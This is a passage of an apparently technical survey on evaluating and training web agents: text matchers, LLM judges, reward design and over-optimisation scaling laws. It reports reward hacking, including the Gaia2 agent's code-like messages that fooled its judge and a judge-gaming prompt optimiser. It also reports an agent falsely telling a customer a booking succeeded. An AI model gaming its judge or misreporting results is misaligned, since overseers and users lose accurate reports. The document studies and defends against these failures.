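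WebShop accepts more synonyms to reduce missed matches, which risks crediting the wrong products. Browsing tasks allow a better check when the answer has a definite type. A program can convert both the answer and the reference to a number, a date or a list and require them to be equal. For example, "1 hour and 3 minutes" matches "63 minutes" because both become 63, but "53 minutes" does not match.

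WebArena-Verified, a 2025 revision of the benchmark by El Hattami and others, takes this approach. Dong and colleagues describe its method as exact matching that accounts for the type of answer and treats equivalent forms as the same. This should reduce both kinds of error. The same date written in a different format would no longer fail, and a list of 21 numbers would not match a single number. But the method can't correct a wrong reference answer, and it helps less with open questions, such as what customers dislike about a product.

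Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TIMEWARP*, describe a benchmark with a particularly detailed set of matching rules. TimeWarp has 231 tasks on an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop based on WebShop's products. Each site comes in six designs, most of them modelled on different periods of the web, so the same task can appear on a page that looks like 2001 or 2025. Its evaluator differs from a plain text search in several ways:

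- It matches only whole words, so "10" doesn't match inside "100".
- It reads "thirteen", "13th" and "57.7 million" as numbers, and requires the exact value unless the task allows a margin.
- It ignores differences in accents, capital letters, spacing and punctuation.
- It can require that certain phrases are absent.
- For yes-or-no questions, it can look only at the first sentence, so that a later explanation doesn't change the verdict.

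Whole-word matching alone would not stop an agent from listing many values, since each would be a separate word. A rule against certain phrases helps only if its author anticipated the wrong answers.

Ishmam and Marino also tested the rules on examples. For each task, language models wrote three correct answers in different styles and three that were wrong but close. The rules had to accept the correct answers and reject both the wrong ones and the reference answers to other tasks. A second model then searched for answers that the rules would misjudge, and the researchers reviewed the difficult cases. This process uncovered five wrong reference answers. Two tasks turned out to be matters of opinion, so they left those to a judge model.

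They also report that the finished rules agreed with a judge model, GPT-5.1, on 99.87% of the episodes of a "teacher" agent that produced training examples. But the judge had accepted 757 of the teacher's 768 episodes, so a program that accepted everything would have agreed with it at least 98.6% of the time. The teacher also received the answers in advance, which probably made its wording closer to the references than an ordinary agent's would be. The tests on close but wrong answers are stronger evidence, because they include the mistakes the rules are supposed to catch.

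Developers can also repair a benchmark by trying to cheat it. Wang and colleagues had one AI system look for ways to score on WebArena without doing the tasks and another patch whatever it found. After three rounds, the first system found no more. They also recommend that, before releasing a benchmark, developers run an agent that returns only empty answers and investigate every task on which it scores. On WebArena, this would have revealed the problem with "N/A" tasks. Exploits may remain even when the system finds none, and a stricter check may reject more correct answers, so developers need to test for both problems.

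For tasks that still need a language model, a developer can ask several judges and take the majority verdict. If five judges each err independently 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.9% of the time. But independence is a strong assumption. If none of the five adds 45 and 8, they will all accept the travel-time answer.

Every repair also makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler et al., 2025) reports that its agent succeeded on 69.6% of WebArena, after "refinements" to the original implementation, compared with 14.4% for the best agent in 2023. Most of that increase must be real progress, because even a false-negative rate of 42% among failures would have raised the 2023 result only to about 50%. But a difference of a few points between two recent agents could come entirely from a change of evaluator.

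Andreux and colleagues add that their agent exceeds human performance when it has multiple attempts. The human success rate of 78% comes from people who tried each task once and were scored by the original evaluator. If a task counts as solved when any attempt passes, false positives accumulate. An evaluator that wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts, independently each time, will accept at least one of ten failed attempts about 18% of the time.

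## Language models as judges of web tasks

Unlike text matching, a judge model doesn't need somebody to write a reference answer for every task. Zhou and colleagues could write reference answers for WebArena because its copies of websites stay the same, but answers on the live web go out of date. If the task is to find the cheapest black leather sofa with at least three seats and four stars, the right answer may change overnight.

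A competent judge can also avoid some of the matchers' worst mistakes. It should accept "1 hour and 3 minutes" for 63 minutes, and reject an answer that lists every number from 0 to 20. But its verdict is still a proxy reward, and an agent can learn to get favourable verdicts without serving the user.

### From verdict to reward

In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to use live websites from screenshots. The model first imitated 412 successful episodes by a much larger model, then practised on about 2,200 tasks with a version of GRPO. In both stages, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decided which episodes counted as successes.

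After each completed practice attempt, GPT-4.1 receives:

- the task
- the agent's final answer
- three recent screenshots
- a list of the agent's actions, with the browser's feedback on each one

The prompt tells the judge to trust the screenshots if they conflict with the list of actions, and to mark the attempt as failed if any part of the task is unfinished. The judge must explain its reasoning before giving a verdict of "SUCCESS" or "NOT SUCCESS".

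One task was to find the five-star dentist closest to zip code 98011. The agent searched for dentists, filtered for five stars and named one 0.2 miles away. But the site was searching around Quincy, Washington, which has a different zip code, and the agent never changed the location. The judge rejected the answer because the screenshots still showed Quincy.

A program then turns the verdict into a reward.

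| Result of the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps producing badly formatted actions until the attempt ends | −1 |
| The agent runs out of steps or gives no final answer | 0, without asking the judge |
| The agent finishes, but its output fails the format check | 0 |
| The judge answers "NOT SUCCESS", or the program can't read its verdict | 0 |
| The judge answers "SUCCESS" and the format is correct | 1 |

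The program checks the judge's reply for "NOT SUCCESS" before "SUCCESS", because the longer phrase contains the shorter one. If it checked for "SUCCESS" first, it would give every rejection the full reward. If the judge takes too long to reply, the program can drop the attempt from training.

The agent makes five attempts at each task, and training skips any task on which all five get the same reward. This normally excludes tasks that are far too hard, but a false positive from the judge can put one back into training. If the judge wrongly accepts one of five failed attempts, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the accepted attempt has an advantage of +2. A judge that wrongly accepted 5% of failures, independently each time, would accept at least one attempt in about 23% of the groups in which every attempt failed, and the agent would learn only the judge's mistakes from those groups.

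A typical run needed 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1 and cost about $545.50, or 1.3 cents per verdict. That is cheaper than human judging, but still expensive for a research group that wants to repeat an experiment many times.

### Training a cheaper judge

To reduce this cost, Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to imitate GPT-4.1. They collected 12,500 varied episodes with GPT-4.1's verdicts and taught the smaller model to produce both the reasoning and the verdict. On 500 other episodes, its verdict matched GPT-4.1's 89.8% of the time.

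That figure measures how closely the small judge matches GPT-4.1, including GPT-4.1's mistakes. If GPT-4.1 agrees with people 88% of the time, as *Weblica*'s GPT-4o judge did, the small judge would agree with people only about 80% of the time. This estimate assumes that the small judge is equally likely to differ from GPT-4.1 whether GPT-4.1 is right or wrong.

Yang and colleagues also tested the small judge on AgentRewardBench, a public collection of 1,302 web episodes labelled by human experts. Of the episodes it accepted, 72.8% were real successes (precision), and it accepted 72.5% of all the real successes (recall). GPT-4o had lower precision (68.1%) and higher recall (80.3%). The episodes came from other agents and lacked most of the browser feedback that the small judge had learned to use, so it would probably do better on its usual input.

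The small judge worked about as well as GPT-4.1 for training. The table gives the agent's success rates on three sets of live-web tasks.

| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation only | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| Trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Trained with the small judge | 68.9% | 67.3% | 68.7% | 68.3% |

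When Yang and colleagues instead used Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, an open model of the same size that had not been trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts, the agent earned a higher reward in training but succeeded much less often in evaluation. They describe this as clear reward hacking. Since the two judges are the same size, training on GPT-4.1's verdicts probably made the other judge harder to exploit.

It is less certain that no agent exploited GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 also scored the evaluation in the comparison that exposed the hacking, so an agent that had learned to fool it would have looked successful. The success rates in the table are better evidence because GPT-4o and o4-mini judged them, but these are also OpenAI models and might share some of GPT-4.1's weaknesses. Yang and colleagues examined 100 episodes by hand and found few judge errors, but all 100 had been judged failures, so the check couldn't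 reveal false positives.

### Text that fools the judge

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) report in *Gaia2* that an agent learned to exploit its judge. Gaia2 is a set of tasks on a simulated smartphone with apps such as email, messages and shopping. Its evaluator compares each change the agent makes, such as sending a message or adding an event, with a list of correct actions. A program checks details that must be exact, such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model checks free text.

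On search tasks, the only action required is a final message with the answer. During reinforcement learning, the agent began to fill this message with increasingly complex text that looked like computer code. In one episode, the agent had to find the contact who appeared most often in the user's calendar. The agent wrote that it would give the result, but continued with a long tangle of nested conditions and never named anyone, and the judge still accepted the message.

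Froger and colleagues say that these messages overwhelmed the judge. They added the same check on message style to every task and saw no further hacking of this kind in later experiments.

An optimiser can also exploit a judge with readable text. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems for reviewing contracts and checking legal compliance in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions to get a better score. A judge compared the system's explanation of each contract problem with a human reviewer's, and gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser changed the instructions so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding problems didn't change.

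These results come from a small in-house test. The compliance suites have fewer than 20 cases each, so 23.1% must be 3 out of 13. Since 80.0% of 13 isn't a whole number, the two rates probably cover different sets of cases, but the increase is still too large to dismiss.

In both examples, the system under evaluation produced the text that fooled the judge. Screenshots are harder to manipulate because the website produces most of what they show. But the OpenWebRL judge also reads the agent's final answer and whatever the agent typed, so the same kind of exploit might work on it.

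### Successes that the judge misses

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RMSWeb*, looked for the opposite error, successes that a judge had marked as failures. Their web agents read the underlying content of a page as well as screenshots, but WebTailBench, one of their test sets, has its own judge, which relies mainly on a selection of the screenshots. Liu and colleagues reviewed every episode that this judge had marked as a failure.

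| Why the judge missed the success | Share of missed successes |
|---|---|
| The agent had read the evidence in the page's underlying content, but the screenshots didn't show enough of it | About 42% |
| The screenshots proved success, but the judge overlooked or never received some of them | About 37% |
| The judge reasoned badly | About 21% |

These percentages are shares of the false negatives that the review found, not of all verdicts or all episodes marked as failures, so they don't show how often the judge was wrong.

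In some of the reasoning errors, the judge invented requirements. In other cases, the agent searched correctly for a booking, but the site had nothing available. WebTailBench's rules count this as a success, but the judge marked it as a failure.

Liu and colleagues had a reason to be generous in their review, because they were reviewing their own agents and used the results to justify switching to a judge that could also use the page's underlying content. Like the reviews of WebArena, theirs covered only failures.

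The causes need different remedies. Giving the judge the page's content would help with the largest group, but it would also give the judge more material to overlook. The OpenWebRL judge gets only three screenshots, so if an agent confirms a price early in a long episode, the screenshots may not show it. An agent trained with such a judge might learn to return to the important page before it finishes, which would add a few steps but do the user little harm.

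### Judging a request part by part

A single verdict on a long shopping request can hide a missed detail. *DeepShop* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits each of its 150 requests into up to three parts: product attributes such as brand and colour, search filters such as a minimum rating or free delivery, and a sorting preference such as the lowest price. GPT-4o judges each part separately from the screenshots and the agent's answer. A program then counts the episode as a success only if every requested part passes. These checks cover ratings, delivery and low prices, which WebShop's score leaves out.

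GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 84% of verdicts about attributes, 80% about filters, 82% about sorting and 86% about overall success. Agreement on overall success can be higher than on the individual parts because a product that fails on two parts still fails overall if the judge wrongly passes one of them.

An agreement of 86% can be weak evidence that a judge is good when most attempts fail. The simplest system that Lyu and colleagues tested succeeded on only 7.33% of the tasks, so a judge that rejected every attempt by that system would be right about 93% of the time.

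Requiring every part to pass also makes the judge reject more correct products and accept fewer wrong ones. Suppose the judge is wrong about 10% of parts, independently, and a request has all three. It would reject about 27% of the products that meet the whole request, but accept only 8% of those that fail on one part and 1% of those that fail on two. This is probably better for training, since false positives usually do more damage than false negatives. The errors may not be independent, though, because one misleading screenshot can affect the judge's decisions on several parts.

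### Criteria with different weights

DeepShop treats every part of a request as essential. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *E-GenRM*, describe a judge from the Chinese shopping platforms Taobao and Tmall that can decide that some requirements matter more than others. It compares two possible responses to a shopper. From the conversation and the shopper's earlier behaviour, it writes a list of criteria with weights that add up to 1. It then scores both responses on each criterion, giving reasons and pointing to evidence. The overall score is

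score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ

where w is the weight of a criterion and v is the response's score on it. The response with the higher total wins.

Weighting the criteria could correct one of WebShop's mistakes. For a customer who values waterproofing at 3, soft soles at 1.5 and the right colour at 1, suitable weights would be about 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. If each criterion scores 0 or 1, a waterproof pair with hard soles in the wrong colour gets 0.55, and a leaking pair with soft soles in the right colour gets 0.45. WebShop scores the leaking pair higher. But the weights help only if the judge correctly works out what the customer values.

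Sun and colleagues trained the judge on records of real shopping that led to a purchase. In each training pair, the better response is the one that fits what the customer did next. The other is usually an altered version with a known fault, such as a false product fact, or it recommends a product that the customer considered but didn't buy. Part of the training also rewards the judge for factual claims that the evidence supports. GPT-5.6 Sol checks those claims, so the judge learned partly from another model's judgments. The labels are imperfect too, since people sometimes buy a product because the platform promoted it.

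To test the judge, e-commerce experts chose the better of two responses in 373 cases. A judge had to pick the same response whichever came first.

| Judge | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, asked directly | 58.98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, asked directly | 69.17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, asked directly | 77.48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, with one set of criteria for all cases | 80.43% |
| E-GenRM, based on Qwen3.5-27B | 82.57% |
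| E-GenRM, with the option of looking up product information and reviews | 87.40% |

Without the lookups, E-GenRM beat the best general-purpose judge by only eight cases out of 373, which could easily be chance. The lookups made a larger difference, although the judge used them in only about 22% of its judgements.

Explicit criteria can make a verdict look careful, but they didn't always make it more accurate. When Gemini 3.8 Flash used new criteria for each case, its agreement fell from 77.48% to 55.50%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 69.17% to 54.69%.

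Sun and colleagues also used E-GenRM to train a shopping assistant on Taobao and tested it on customers for 14 days. Satisfaction was 2.33 percentage points higher than in the control group (p = 0.0082), and the rate of effective assistance was 1.39 points higher (p = 0.0433). These gains are small, and the second is only just significant, but they were measured with real customers. Most evidence about judges comes from comparing them with labels or other judges.

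### Rubrics that make a judge less generous

Judges often give credit for a confident account of a task that the agent didn't complete. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tried to reduce this by improving the judge's rubric, its written instructions on what to look for, without changing the judge model. They started with a general rubric and used it to judge episodes whose outcomes they knew. A language model then read the mistakes and wrote a new rubric, which they kept if it did at least as well as the earlier ones on separate episodes.

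A test of the method on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both agent and judge. In one episode, the agent tried to book a flight and got an error because the payment didn't match the price, but it told the customer that the booking was successful. The judge accepted this claim under the general rubric and rejected it under the new one.

| Result on 62 τ-bench episodes | General rubric | New rubric |
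|---|---|---|
| Failures wrongly accepted, out of 52 | 9 | 6 |
| Successes correctly accepted, out of 10 | 2 | 2 |

The new rubric reduced the number of failures the judge accepted from nine to six, a drop of a third, though Quinn and colleagues say that it accepts failures "about half as often". Overall accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.4%, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant, and rejecting every episode would have been 83.9% accurate. With the new rubric, six of the eight episodes the judge accepted were still failures, so an agent trained on those verdicts would get most of its rewards for failing.

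On WebShop, the new rubric only reduced wrongly accepted failures from 23 to 22 out of 47. Quinn and colleagues treated WebShop's own reward as the truth and counted any reward above zero as a success. A judge that correctly rejected the cabinet lights or the red sneakers with hard soles would therefore count as wrong.

Wahi also found that rewriting a rubric had little effect. Over four rounds of changes to the instructions, a judge of code quality agreed with the reference score on 23 to 25 of 54 software projects, no better than at the start. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, without changing the rubric, raised this from 23 to 28. (For 39 of the projects, the reference scores came from another language model rather than from people.)

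### Comparing matchers and judges

Wahi describes a project in which a matcher and a judge were both too strict. The matcher checked which passage of a contract the system had quoted. It divided the number of different words the quote shared with the reference passage by the number of different words in the two combined, and required at least 0.5. If the reference has 40 different words and the system quotes only the 15 that matter, the score is 0.375 and the answer fails. The judge rejected a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase, much as a text matcher would.

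Liu and colleagues point out that looser matching, such as a text-similarity score, can give high marks to a web address that is nearly identical to the right one but has the wrong date. They instead train their agents with separate rules for each type of action, giving 1.0 for an exact match, 0.7 if the core is correct, 0.3 for the right type of action with a wrong key detail, and 0 otherwise. Even these rules can't reward a different but equally good way of completing the task.

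Published error rates for matchers and judges are hard to compare fairly, because developers usually give matchers the tasks with short, definite answers and leave the harder ones to judges. A matcher might do far worse than a judge on the tasks that judges get. Froger and colleagues made a better comparison with Gaia2, testing two evaluators on the same 450 hand-labelled episodes. One was a language model that received all the actions and rules in a single prompt. The other was Gaia2's own evaluator, which uses the same model only for free text and applies exact checks to everything else.

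| Evaluator | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Exact checks and language model | 98% | 99% | 95% |

These figures imply that the language model alone accepted about a third of the failed episodes, while the combination accepted fewer than 1%. The combination also reached 98% precision and 89% recall with each of two other language models. How the work was divided therefore seems to matter more than the choice of model.

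The combination needs a list of correct actions for every task, which is rarely practical on the live web. It can also reject valid alternatives, such as sending the right message through a different app. Froger and colleagues took the 450 episodes from agents running on various models, not from an agent trained against the evaluator, so the 99% precision is weak evidence of how precise the evaluator would be in training.

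## How over-optimisation grows, and how it is detected and limited

How soon an agent over-optimises its reward depends partly on how far training has moved its behaviour from the starting point, so researchers usually measure that distance first.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. If π₀ is the starting policy and π is the optimised one, then

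KL = average of log(π(y) ÷ π₀(y))

where y is an output drawn from the optimised policy and the logarithm is natural. Suppose an agent originally opened the first and second search results equally often, and after training it opens the first 90% of the time. The KL for this choice is 0.9 × log(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.37. It would be the same if the agent had come to prefer the second result, because KL measures how much behaviour has changed and not whether the change is good. Over an episode, the KLs of the separate choices add up.

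KL also applies to best-of-n selection, in which a program keeps the highest-scoring of a model's n attempts. The model stays the same, but the attempts that survive follow a different distribution. The usual formula for its KL from the original is

log n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive the formula by ranking every possible attempt by score, with rank u between 0 and 1. A single attempt is equally likely to have any rank, so its density is 1. The best of n attempts has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The average of log(n × uⁿ⁻¹) over the selected attempts is log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n), which is the formula. It gives 0.81 for n = 5, 2.93 for n = 50 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

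This derivation assumes that no two attempts share a rank. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had assumed to be exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better output certain, so the KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the exact value when every output is very improbable, as with long pieces of text.

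Ties have a similar effect in WebShop. If an agent earns the full reward on 30% of its attempts at a task, and the program breaks ties at random, even a very large n only removes the other 70%, so the KL can't exceed log(1 ÷ 0.3), or about 1.2. Selection alone therefore can't move an agent very far from its original behaviour when the score is capped, although training still can.

### The scaling curves of 2022

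Tracking the true objective throughout optimisation is expensive if people have to judge every output. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI instead used a large reward model, which is a language model trained to score answers by how much people would like them. They used this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a separate language model against a smaller model's score and used the gold model only to check the results.

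They describe the gain in gold reward in terms of d, the square root of KL. The best fits were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α describes the early gain and β the later loss. They found these formulas by trying different curves, not from theory. The best-of-n formula did pass a fair test, because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

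Take best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.1, values chosen for easy arithmetic.

| d | KL | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, which is 5 here, and falls to zero at twice that distance. The proxy score rises roughly in a straight line with d, so a developer who looks only at the proxy sees steady progress up to d = 10, where the model is no better than at the start.

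Reaching a KL of 25 would take about 200 billion attempts, so nobody would reach this peak by selection. With β = 0.25, the peak moves to d = 2, which takes only about 150 attempts. How soon over-optimisation starts therefore depends heavily on β, which a developer can't estimate without some measure of the true objective.

For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and reaches zero when d is 7.4. Each formula needs its own fitted coefficients, so using the same α and β in both doesn't show which method is safer.

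Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more preference data led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller policy's. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL is a poor way to compare optimisation pressure between methods. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline in gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy's answers move away from the kind the reward model learned from.

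The formula for reinforcement learning also suggests that replacing the reward model during training helps. If developers split a run into k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh judgements before each one, the final gain rises by βd log k. This result assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up, and it can't hold for arbitrarily many stages.

One weakness of the design is that the gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement, so any behaviour that both models wrongly score highly looks like real progress. The curves also come from general written instructions, not web tasks. Gao and colleagues mention visually similar results for WebGPT, a model that answers questions using a browser, but they report no fitted curve for it. A matching program like WebShop's has no parameter count or preference data, so these trends can't predict its β.

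### What later studies confirm and limit

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the early part of the curve, where the gain grows with the square root of KL. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution and a developer learns about them from M comparisons between pairs of answers. If K is the amount of KL that the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

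√(min(log M, K))

A larger KL distance K allows a larger gain until K reaches about log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Beyond that, the comparisons don't contain enough information to support further improvement, and a larger distance only adds risk. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise the achievable gain by about 12%.

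The researchers tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The formula gives a limit on what is possible with a given amount of data, but doesn't predict how steeply a badly chosen policy declines. The prompts came from general chat, including code and mathematics.

The decline appears clearly in creative writing. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories that a judge model would prefer. A separate gold judge, with 32 billion parameters, compared stories from different stages of training and gave each stage an Elo rating. With one training judge, a 4-billion-parameter model that reasoned before its verdict, the writer's gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale,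 the final writer would win only about 15% of comparisons with the version at the peak.

An untrained version of the same judge produced a writer whose rating peaked lower but was 542 at step 460. The trained judge was much more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but it had produced the worse writer by the end of training.

Other results in the study support the same conclusion. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed stories at every size tested, but judges that answered immediately produced writers with higher peak scores in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference. The ranking also depends on the gold judge, which agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of story pairs. A limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

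### A search agent that lost accuracy as its reward rose

Language-model writing has only one step, while a web agent takes many. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes over-optimisation in an agent that answers questions by searching a fixed collection of Wikipedia pages. Its policy was a 4-billion-parameter language model, and its reward added five parts:

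- word overlap between its answer and the reference answer, called F1
- points for grounding, meaning that the answer's words appear in the retrieved text
- a penalty for each search
- a penalty for repeating similar searches
- a penalty for badly formed commands

Only F1 measures whether the answer is right. The other parts were meant to encourage good habits, such as looking things up instead of answering from memory. Verma also measured accuracy on held-out questions by exact match with the reference answer.

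| Training step | Training reward | Held-out accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% | Grounding improving, searches under control |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, about one search per question |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Poor | Outputs too long and cut off |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Poor | Same problem after a longer limit |

Outputs were hitting their length limit at step 1,302, so Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again by step 1,416. The new diagnosis was that the agent could earn points for good habits even when its answer was wrong, and these points were easier to get than correct answers.

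Verma sometimes dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1,302, but the figures show that it had happened by step 1,000. The book also describes the agent as searching a lot, which doesn't fit one search per question. More likely, the penalties taught the agent to search once and repeat words from the results. That would hurt accuracy most on questions that need two or three searches.

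The evidence that accuracy fell is only suggestive. Two later evaluations of the same version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of about 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma does not resolve the discrepancy. That gap is larger than the drop from 26.8% to 19.9% in the timeline. If the same test produced both timeline figures, the drop is more trustworthy than this comparison suggests.

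The remedy was to multiply the points and penalties for habits by a gate that depends on the answer:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding points − penalties)

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at F1 = 0 to 0.73 at F1 = 1. The next table uses an invented weight of 0.4 for grounding and assumes no penalties.

| Answer | F1 | Grounding | Plain sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
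| Wrong but fully grounded | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Half right and fully grounded | 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Mostly right but ungrounded | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Right and fully grounded | 1 | 1 | 1.40 | 1.29 |

The plain sum ranks the half-right answer above the mostly right one, and the gate reverses this order. Like a multiplicative shopping reward, the gate removes easy points for a failed attempt. It also removes the penalties, so a wrong answer after twenty searches scores the same as a wrong answer after one. If the agent almost never gets an answer even partly right, the gate stays closed and the agent learns nothing about good habits from the reward.

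Verma reports that the hacking stopped under the gated reward. In a later comparison, an agent trained on the plain sum got worse but did not collapse. The plain sum therefore explains the falling accuracy better than it explains the final breakdown, which may have come partly from unstable training.

### Comparing reward with success on web tasks

Testing whether a reward stays useful under optimisation pressure takes less compute with best-of-n selection. In *WEB-SHEPHERD*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to score individual steps on a website. For each task, the model writes a checklist of subgoals and then estimates how far a proposed action advances each one. At every step, an agent proposed five actions and carried out the one with the highest reward. They then measured success on the 165 browsing tasks of WebArena-Lite, using the benchmark's separate evaluator.

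| Agent | No selection | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.64% | 24.24% | 34.55% |
| GPT-4o | 31.52% | 26.67% | 39.39% |

The stronger agent, GPT-4o, completed eight fewer of the 165 tasks when it took the actions that GPT-4o-mini scored highest. Those actions were apparently less useful on these tasks than GPT-4o's own choices. But the drop is small and five of the eight tasks were on one site, so it could be chance. The 18 additional tasks that the weaker agent completed with Web-Shepherd are harder to attribute to chance.

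Kim and colleagues also plotted the reward over the course of 30 successful and 30 failed episodes. It rose steadily in the successes and stayed fairly flat in the failures. This means that the reward tracks real progress even in episodes it helped to steer. But an average can hide a few failures with high rewards, and training would reinforce those episodes.

The experiment shows that Web-Shepherd is useful under mild optimisation pressure. Choosing the best of five proposed actions adds at most 0.81 to the KL divergence at each step, or about 8 over ten steps, and less if the proposals include duplicates. To see where over-optimisation begins, the researchers would have needed to test several numbers of proposals and look for a point where reward kept rising but success fell. They leave reinforcement learning with this reward to future work. They also found checklists that included filters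 the website didn't have, and an agent trained on one of these would lose reward for not using them.

### A separate, held-out evaluator

The most direct safeguard is a second evaluator that is not used in training. Verma's run used exact match on held-out questions, and without that check the run would have seemed to be going well at step 1,000. For a shopping agent, the second evaluator could be a person who judges purchases using only the instruction and the product page.

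A held-out evaluator misses any error it shares with the training reward. For example, a person who checked purchases against WebShop's stored record would miss errors in that record. The evaluator also stops being independent if developers repeatedly use it to choose between versions of an agent.

The check needs a large enough sample to detect the problem. Each measurement needs about 300 separate questions for a fall from 26.8% to 19.9% to be twice its standard error. A weekly review of 30 episodes could easily miss a fall of that size.

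### Early stopping

Once the held-out score starts to fall, a developer can stop training and go back to the best earlier version. This would have kept Verma's agent at about 26.8% and the story writer near its peak of 803. Stopping early requires no change to the reward, but gives up any improvement a better reward would have allowed.

The best earlier version will also look better than it is, because the highest of many noisy measurements is partly luck. Raychev and colleagues measured their writers every ten steps, usually 47 times per run. Testing the chosen version again gives a fairer figure.

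Stopping when the training reward levels off is riskier. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) describes Occamy-1.0, a language model trained for long office tasks. In one run, the reward stayed flat for a long time while the agent kept changing how often it used several tools at once. The reward began to rise only after that frequency settled. The team therefore tracks tool use, the number of turns and episode length alongside the reward. They inspect a run when its behaviour changes without explanation, but they don't automatically stop it.

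### A penalty for moving too far

Developers can also subtract a KL penalty from the reward, so that training maximises

average proxy reward − b × KL

where b sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution, as Beirami and colleagues give it, multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(reward ÷ b) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

This solution shows which loopholes a penalty can limit. Suppose the reward is 0 or 1, b is 0.1, and the starting agent uses a loophole in 0.1% of attempts. The percentages below are calculated from the formula.

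| Task | Honest success before | Honest success after | Loophole before | Loophole after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the agent can sometimes do | 20% | 99.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| One the agent can never do honestly | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 95.7% |

On the first task, honest successes and the loophole earn the same reward, so honest successes remain 200 times as common as the loophole. On the second, only the loophole earns any reward, so it comes to make up most attempts. Doubling b to 0.2 would limit it to about 13% of attempts, but would also slow learning on all other tasks. Impossible or very hard tasks are therefore the most dangerous under a penalty, at least in this idealised solution, which real training only approximates.

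In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. At a given KL, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, but the proxy score was higher with it, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. The penalty also doesn't measure whether a change is harmful. A new writing style may add a lot of KL without affecting the user, but a small change that harms the user, such as always clicking a sponsored product, may add very little.

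### Testing the evaluator on altered solutions

A developer can look for loopholes before any agent trains on them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing the evaluator, which means feeding it many generated inputs to find ones it scores wrongly. A developer can also damage a correct solution in a known way and check whether the evaluator detects the damage.

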